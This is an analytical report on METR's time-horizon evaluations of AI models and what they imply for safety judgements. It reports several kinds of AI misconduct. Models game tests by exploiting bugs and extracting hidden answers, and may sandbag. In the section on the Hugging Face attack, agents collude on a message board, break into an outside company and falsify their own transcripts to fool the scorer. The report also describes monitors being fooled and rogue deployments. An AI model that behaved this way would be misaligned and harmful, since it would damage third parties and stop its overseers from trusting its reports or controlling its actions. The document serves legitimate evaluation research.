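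Nearly half of the flagged runs were false alarms, so automatically penalising every flagged run would have been unfair to the model. The same monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, so METR probably missed few hacks of a familiar kind. That figure doesn't show how well the monitor catches new kinds.

METR also found seven tasks on which the model seemed to fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as ambiguous instructions. When METR removed these tasks and counted all the reward hacks as successes, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. For this model, the treatment of cheating changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.4, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

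### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating mattered far more in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

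| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time human work.

The results differ so much because METR's curve is sensitive to outcomes on the longest tasks. Suppose a model is tested on tasks of only two lengths. On one-hour tasks, it passes 90% of its runs, all honestly. On 16-hour tasks, it passes 40% of its runs honestly, passes 35% by cheating and fails the other 25%.

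| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | Fall in log-odds per doubling | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 0.65 | 10 hours |
| Discarded | 62% | 0.43 | 34 hours |
| Successes | 75% | 0.27 | 256 hours |

The log-odds at one hour are 2.20, and 16 hours is four doublings longer. If cheating counts as failure, the log-odds fall to −0.41 at 16 hours. They pass zero, which marks the 50% horizon, after about 3.4 doublings, at roughly ten hours. If cheating counts as success, they fall only to 1.10 at 16 hours and reach zero after eight doublings, at 256 hours. Counting cheating as success therefore less than doubles the success rate on the 16-hour tasks but makes the horizon about 25 times as long.

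The ten-hour result lies between two task lengths that the model attempted. The 256-hour result extrapolates to tasks 16 times as long as the longest in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol's results have the same problem, since 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR has only 186 runs on tasks of eight hours or more (six on each of 31 tasks), so rescoring a fairly small number of them can determine where the curve crosses 50%.

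Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and it probably also makes the model look more capable than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. If models cheat mostly on tasks they would struggle to complete honestly, discarding those runs removes many that would otherwise have been failures.

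Counting cheating as failure could make the 11.3-hour figure too low as an estimate of ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Any cheating that METR missed makes the figure too high. It is still the most useful of the three figures for someone who wants the work done, since a run that passes by cheating leaves the task unfinished.

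The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty about which runs involved cheating or how to count them. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but it cannot be used as evidence that the trend had continued, because it assumes so. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

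### Comparisons between models

An error common to all models would hardly affect METR's trend, but some models cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability of any model, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75%, and Grok reached 78%.

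These rates do not carry over to METR's suite, where the tasks and the opportunities to cheat are different. But if METR misses the same share of cheating runs for every model, the models that cheat most gain the most from the missed runs. The usual rule also penalises those models most for the cheating runs METR catches. So a difference between two models' horizons can partly reflect a difference in how often they cheat.

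METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that simple rules such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. Adding such a rule could therefore change a model's measured horizon without changing its skills. The effect would be largest for models that cheat often but obey explicit rules.

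### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging has the opposite effect, lowering the measured horizon. A model that could honestly pass 75% of the 16-hour tasks in the example, but deliberately failed often enough to score 40%, would have a measured horizon of ten hours instead of 256.

Evaluators also have less evidence of a deliberate failure than of a reward hack. A reviewer can check a reward hack's suspicious pass against the task's rules, but a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one, and a hard suite produces many genuine failures. METR therefore looks for signs of intent in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the result fits other evidence about the model.

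METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, or sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some with a monitor and others by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. In an earlier test, a GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

This search could have missed many cases, and METR described its evidence as weak. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from RE-Bench, whose tasks METR uses for the horizon, and 11 of those came from an early version of the model. Even if the monitor were perfect and the runs independent, finding no cases in 31 transcripts would be consistent with a rate of up to about 9%.

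METR found stronger evidence against sandbagging outside the transcripts. The model's horizon was on trend, other benchmarks also showed a modest improvement over GPT-5, and OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, though METR did not verify this. To hide a large jump in ability, the model would have had to hold back by similar amounts on several tests. Slight sandbagging is much harder to rule out because the horizon's confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

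In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning would probably work. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

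On this evidence, an elaborate plan to deceive evaluators would probably show up in a model's reasoning. Sandbagging may not need one, since a model can fail a programming task by leaving in one bug. Transcripts that show no sign of deception are therefore better evidence against elaborate plans than against occasional deliberate mistakes.

### Recognising a test

A model can deliberately underperform on tests but not in real work only if it can tell the two apart. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily identify a METR task as a test. That does not mean the model acted on that knowledge, and evaluators have found it hard to establish whether models do.

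Apollo Research had noticed that GPT-5 tended not to deceive when it recognised a test. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo withdrew the claim that this was clear evidence that recognising the test made GPT-5 behave well. The correlation could have other causes. For example, the scenarios that look most artificial may also give a model the least reason to deceive.

The same evaluation found covert actions in 2.46% of GPT-5's runs, averaged over 24 environments, compared with 5.12% for o3. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual safety training, had a rate of 28.36%. The tests detected a large difference in behaviour between two versions of one model, but they could not show how much of the standard version's good behaviour would continue outside a test.

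During an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. If those percentages count remarks in the model's reasoning, the rise may mean that the model got better at recognising tests, or only that it mentioned them more often.

Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, but OpenAI's system card warns that it may instead have recognised them without writing this down. METR saw substantial situational awareness in the model and reasoning about the evaluation environment, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

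Developers can try to avoid this problem by making the test resemble real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model respond instead. In about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, the new model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. These prompts contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario, so the rate is probably a better guide to ordinary conduct. However, the rate covers only situations that employees had already brought to a model, and it does not yield a time horizon.

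METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment and was willing to report them, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. The detected cases are good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misconduct, but weaker evidence that it catches careful misconduct, because they are the cases a model failed to hide. METR partly accepts this point and writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection.

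### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report.

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness they named, and agents given these tasks often started looking for ways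 to cheat.

Some agents noticed that others were using the same software infrastructure, and one of them set up a message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

The agents appear to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of the board being created, they had found a way to produce the required data without completing their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject data obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents could have cheated successfully days earlier, and their mistaken belief about the test led them to attack an outside company.

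The same belief led agents to research how to falsify their own transcripts. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Similar falsification could also distort horizon measurements, because METR relies on records of runs to find cheating.

The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but produced information for the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

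Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they mention. The main numbers are therefore better established than the motive, which the investigators had to infer from messages and reasoning.

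One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader of that essay suggested that the agents may have used communication and concealment simply because they were trying very hard to complete their tasks. The report's account of the motive fits this suggestion. This explanation does not make the attack less serious, because the agents recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway.

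### What a single-agent horizon could have shown

In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of about 11 hours showed that single agents could do long, difficult technical work, including cybersecurity tasks. This made it plausible that agents could find weaknesses in real systems, but it did not indicate that they would attack an outside company.

METR's June assessment contained more specific warnings, including the record rate of cheating, the attempts to get around restrictions, and cases in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. These warnings came from reading the runs and from incidents that OpenAI disclosed, and the 11.3-hour figure alone does not show any of them.

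METR's suite also excludes, by design, several conditions that led to the attack. METR tries to repair or remove impossible tasks, which gave many agents in OpenAI's test a reason to cheat. METR runs each agent separately, so an agent cannot find a message board or recruit others. METR's public chart covers only public models, so it did not include the unreleased model.

The time horizon is also the wrong measure of what the group achieved. METR's tasks exclude work that many people could do in parallel, but hundreds of agents can test different ideas, share the results, and make progress on a problem that would take any one of them too long. The gain depends on how well the agents share information and divide the work, and two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in both.

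Contact between agents would undermine even an ordinary horizon measurement. METR treats its six runs of each task as independent attempts. If one agent could pass a solution or a way of cheating to the other five, six successes might reflect a single discovery, and the model's measured horizon would rise even though no agent had become more capable.

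## What a time horizon can support in a safety judgement

Evaluators have used time horizons mainly to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. This argument from inability has three steps:

1. A feared act, such as developing a better AI model without human help, requires long and difficult technical work.
2. The model fails at most technical work that is much shorter.
3. The model therefore cannot yet carry out the act.

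A short time horizon can be good evidence that a model cannot do something, but a long one does not show that the model is dangerous. Harm also requires an opportunity, a model or user willing to take it, and often skills that METR's task suite does not test.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only if the act needs long technical work. Automating AI research plausibly does, since such research takes skilled teams months. Leaving a known fault out of a report does not, nor does persuading a stranger, which takes minutes.

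The test must also have drawn out the model's full ability. A better scaffold or a larger budget can turn failures into successes, as happened when AISI lifted its token limit. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would look less able than it is.

The judgement holds only if extra agents or human helpers do not close the gap. The model in the earlier example, with a 50% time horizon of one hour, had about a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. The real figure would be lower, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. But an attacker may need only one success, and agents that share discoveries, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, can do better than the same number working alone. A person could also take over the steps at which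 the model usually fails.

Finally, the work must not be easier when done covertly. It is usually harder, because the agent must also avoid notice. However, METR counts a run as a failure if the agent cheats, so an agent that steals a password instead of solving the problem would fail the test but might succeed in an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is much longer when cheating counts as success, but that figure is no better as an estimate of its ability to attack, because many of the bugs it exploited were in the test environment.

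### METR's report on GPT-5

METR used the argument in its August 2025 report on GPT-5, which covered three threats. The first was automated AI research, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times as productive or otherwise causes very rapid progress. The second was rogue replication, in which a model runs copies of itself outside anyone's control. METR expected this to require maintaining computer infrastructure, acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The third was strategic sabotage, in which a model broadly misleads its evaluators or undermines later AI development in a way that makes the other threats worse.

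METR argued that all three required abilities well beyond those of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR said it would become concerned at a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours or an 80% horizon of eight hours.

Sabotage is the hardest of the three to rule out this way, since a model capable of it might also fail the tests on purpose. METR therefore also relied on an AI monitor that read GPT-5's reasoning, and on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. METR wrote in its progress report for June to August 2025 that these answers made it more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. It could not check all of the answers independently, so part of the safety case depended on OpenAI's honesty.

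The relevance of a time horizon also depends on how sabotage is defined. A two-hour horizon is relevant evidence about whether GPT-5 could run a broad campaign to mislead researchers, because that would take planning and sustained technical work. Inserting a single deliberate bug would not require that, so GPT-5's horizon gives no reason to think it couldn't do so.

Anthropic soon made its case about sabotage in a separate document. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic claimed that the models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. This judgement covers what the models would do in their actual positions as well as what they could do.

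### How the margin shrank

METR's 40-hour level was about 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon, a gap of about 4.1 doublings. Closing that gap would have taken about 28 months at the long-run pace of one doubling every 207 days, or about a year at the faster pace of one every 89 days, which METR estimated from models since 2024.

The argument still held in November 2025, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, on the condition that nothing important had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. If something important had changed, past growth would have been a poor guide to the next model.

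By spring 2026 METR could no longer rely on models failing at long technical work. In May it published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, based on a study of internal models at four developers. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could finish some of these tasks that would take people weeks.

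METR still found important limits of a different kind, with agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR judged it plausible that the four developers' agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge or permission, and that they had a motive to do so. But they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

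The conclusion still rested partly on what agents could not do. But it now depended on whether they could evade people who were looking for them, which METR's ordinary tasks do not test. METR drew on six benchmarks, reports from the companies, known incidents and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misaligned behaviour. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

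METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under METR's usual rule, the upper end of the model's confidence interval was 40 hours, the level of concern in the GPT-5 report. Evaluators could no longer use the measurement to rule out that level with any confidence, though the result did not show that the model had reached it.

Developers' own arguments from inability also had problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk through automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

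### METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied that kind of acceleration directly between 12 August and 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic, with access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

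Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October. A chart of only public models would not have shown part of the change.

The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices, and 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

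Toby Ord objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have produced a one-off jump. Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the study on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that allowing for this also gives about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but outsiders cannot judge whether the other reasons were good.

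Lewis's objection that capability scales lack fixed intervals also applies to the figure of 1.9. The objection would matter less if the speed-up appeared in quantities with a fixed unit, such as the computing power needed to reach a given result. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public cannot tell how much those data support the estimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI helped mainly by assisting people, not by doing research alone. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

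In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used much weaker models, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution about such estimates.

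OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to OpenAI, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. People may think more carefully about a trade-off than about a request to name a multiple, but this trade-off was hypothetical.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

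Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason that would apply to any honest study of the subject, but the hidden evidence is still just as hard for outsiders to weigh.

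#### Tasks that are easy to measure

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR warns that an index of easily verified tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same caveat for an earlier acceleration in 2024, which it found mainly in programming and mathematics. In a small follow-up to METR's 2025 trial, an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

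Test scores could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes METR's point that improvement in AI mathematics scores had not sped up much even as AI began to solve famous open problems. Outsiders have little besides such scores to go on, because Anthropic has not published data on real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's or Google's, as Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The study matters for a formal safety commitment as well as for forecasts. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had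 already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning.

Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on which progress counts. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress in METR's estimate of 1.9, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic has since settled the practical question by stating in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, according to Rodriguez. It based this partly on what it expects from its next models.

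### What safety frameworks track

In their safety frameworks, developers set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR helps companies write these frameworks, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Developers can also voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

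| Framework | Persuasion or manipulation | Deception | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | No tracked category; OpenAI relies on rules for model behaviour and use | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are areas for research, without thresholds | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy and self-replication are areas for research |
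| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | No threshold | Covers sabotage by models with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Exploratory levels for reasoning and stealth that could undermine human control | Thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research |
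| EU code of practice (July 2025) | One of four risks that developers must assess | A possible source of loss of control, another of the four | Self-replication and autonomous AI development are also possible sources of loss of control |

For automated research, the companies mostly define these thresholds by how much AI speeds up progress or whose work it can do, and none of the thresholds is a number of hours. OpenAI's "high" level, for example, is AI that has the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A time horizon can give early warning that such a level is near, but telling whether a company has reached it requires a study of actual research.

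The frameworks disagree most about persuasion. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. The EU's definition covers attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it from the second. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that it did not understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it.

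The finding that AI can out-persuade professional canvassers weakens the case for leaving persuasion out of a safety judgement. But the effect fades quickly, which makes it hard to set a threshold for persuasion, and a general capability score is a poor substitute for one.

On deception, the frameworks mostly cover whether a model could evade control. Under the EU code, developers should also consider the model's propensities and minimise the risk that it underperforms on a test, whether because the evaluators used it badly or because it sandbagged. The argument from inability assumes that the model showed its full ability on the test.

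### Threats and the measurements they need

A time horizon is most useful for judging threats that consist mostly of long technical work, and least useful when the danger comes from influence over people or from how a model chooses to behave.

| Threat | Abilities it needs | What a time horizon says | Other measurement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Long engineering projects, choice of research directions, recovery from failed experiments | A short horizon is good evidence against full automation, but not against a large speed-up from AI assistance | The rate of progress inside companies, including unreleased models; success on real research tasks; how often people have to intervene |
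| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, combining several steps, avoiding defenders | A horizon from cybersecurity tasks indicates what one unaided agent can do, within the test's budget | Tests against networks with active human defenders, with larger budgets, groups of agents and human helpers |
| Mass persuasion | Convincing messages, access to an audience, repeated contact | Almost nothing, because conversation time does not measure difficulty | Randomised experiments with long follow-up, measures of behaviour as well as opinion, and data on how many people the messages reach |
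| Covert sabotage | An opportunity, willingness to act, and concealment; elaborate plans also need long technical work | A short horizon counts against a long operation by one agent, but not against a deliberate bug or a misleading report | Propensity tests in realistic work, comparison of agents' reports with records of their actions, and trials in which people try to defeat the monitoring |
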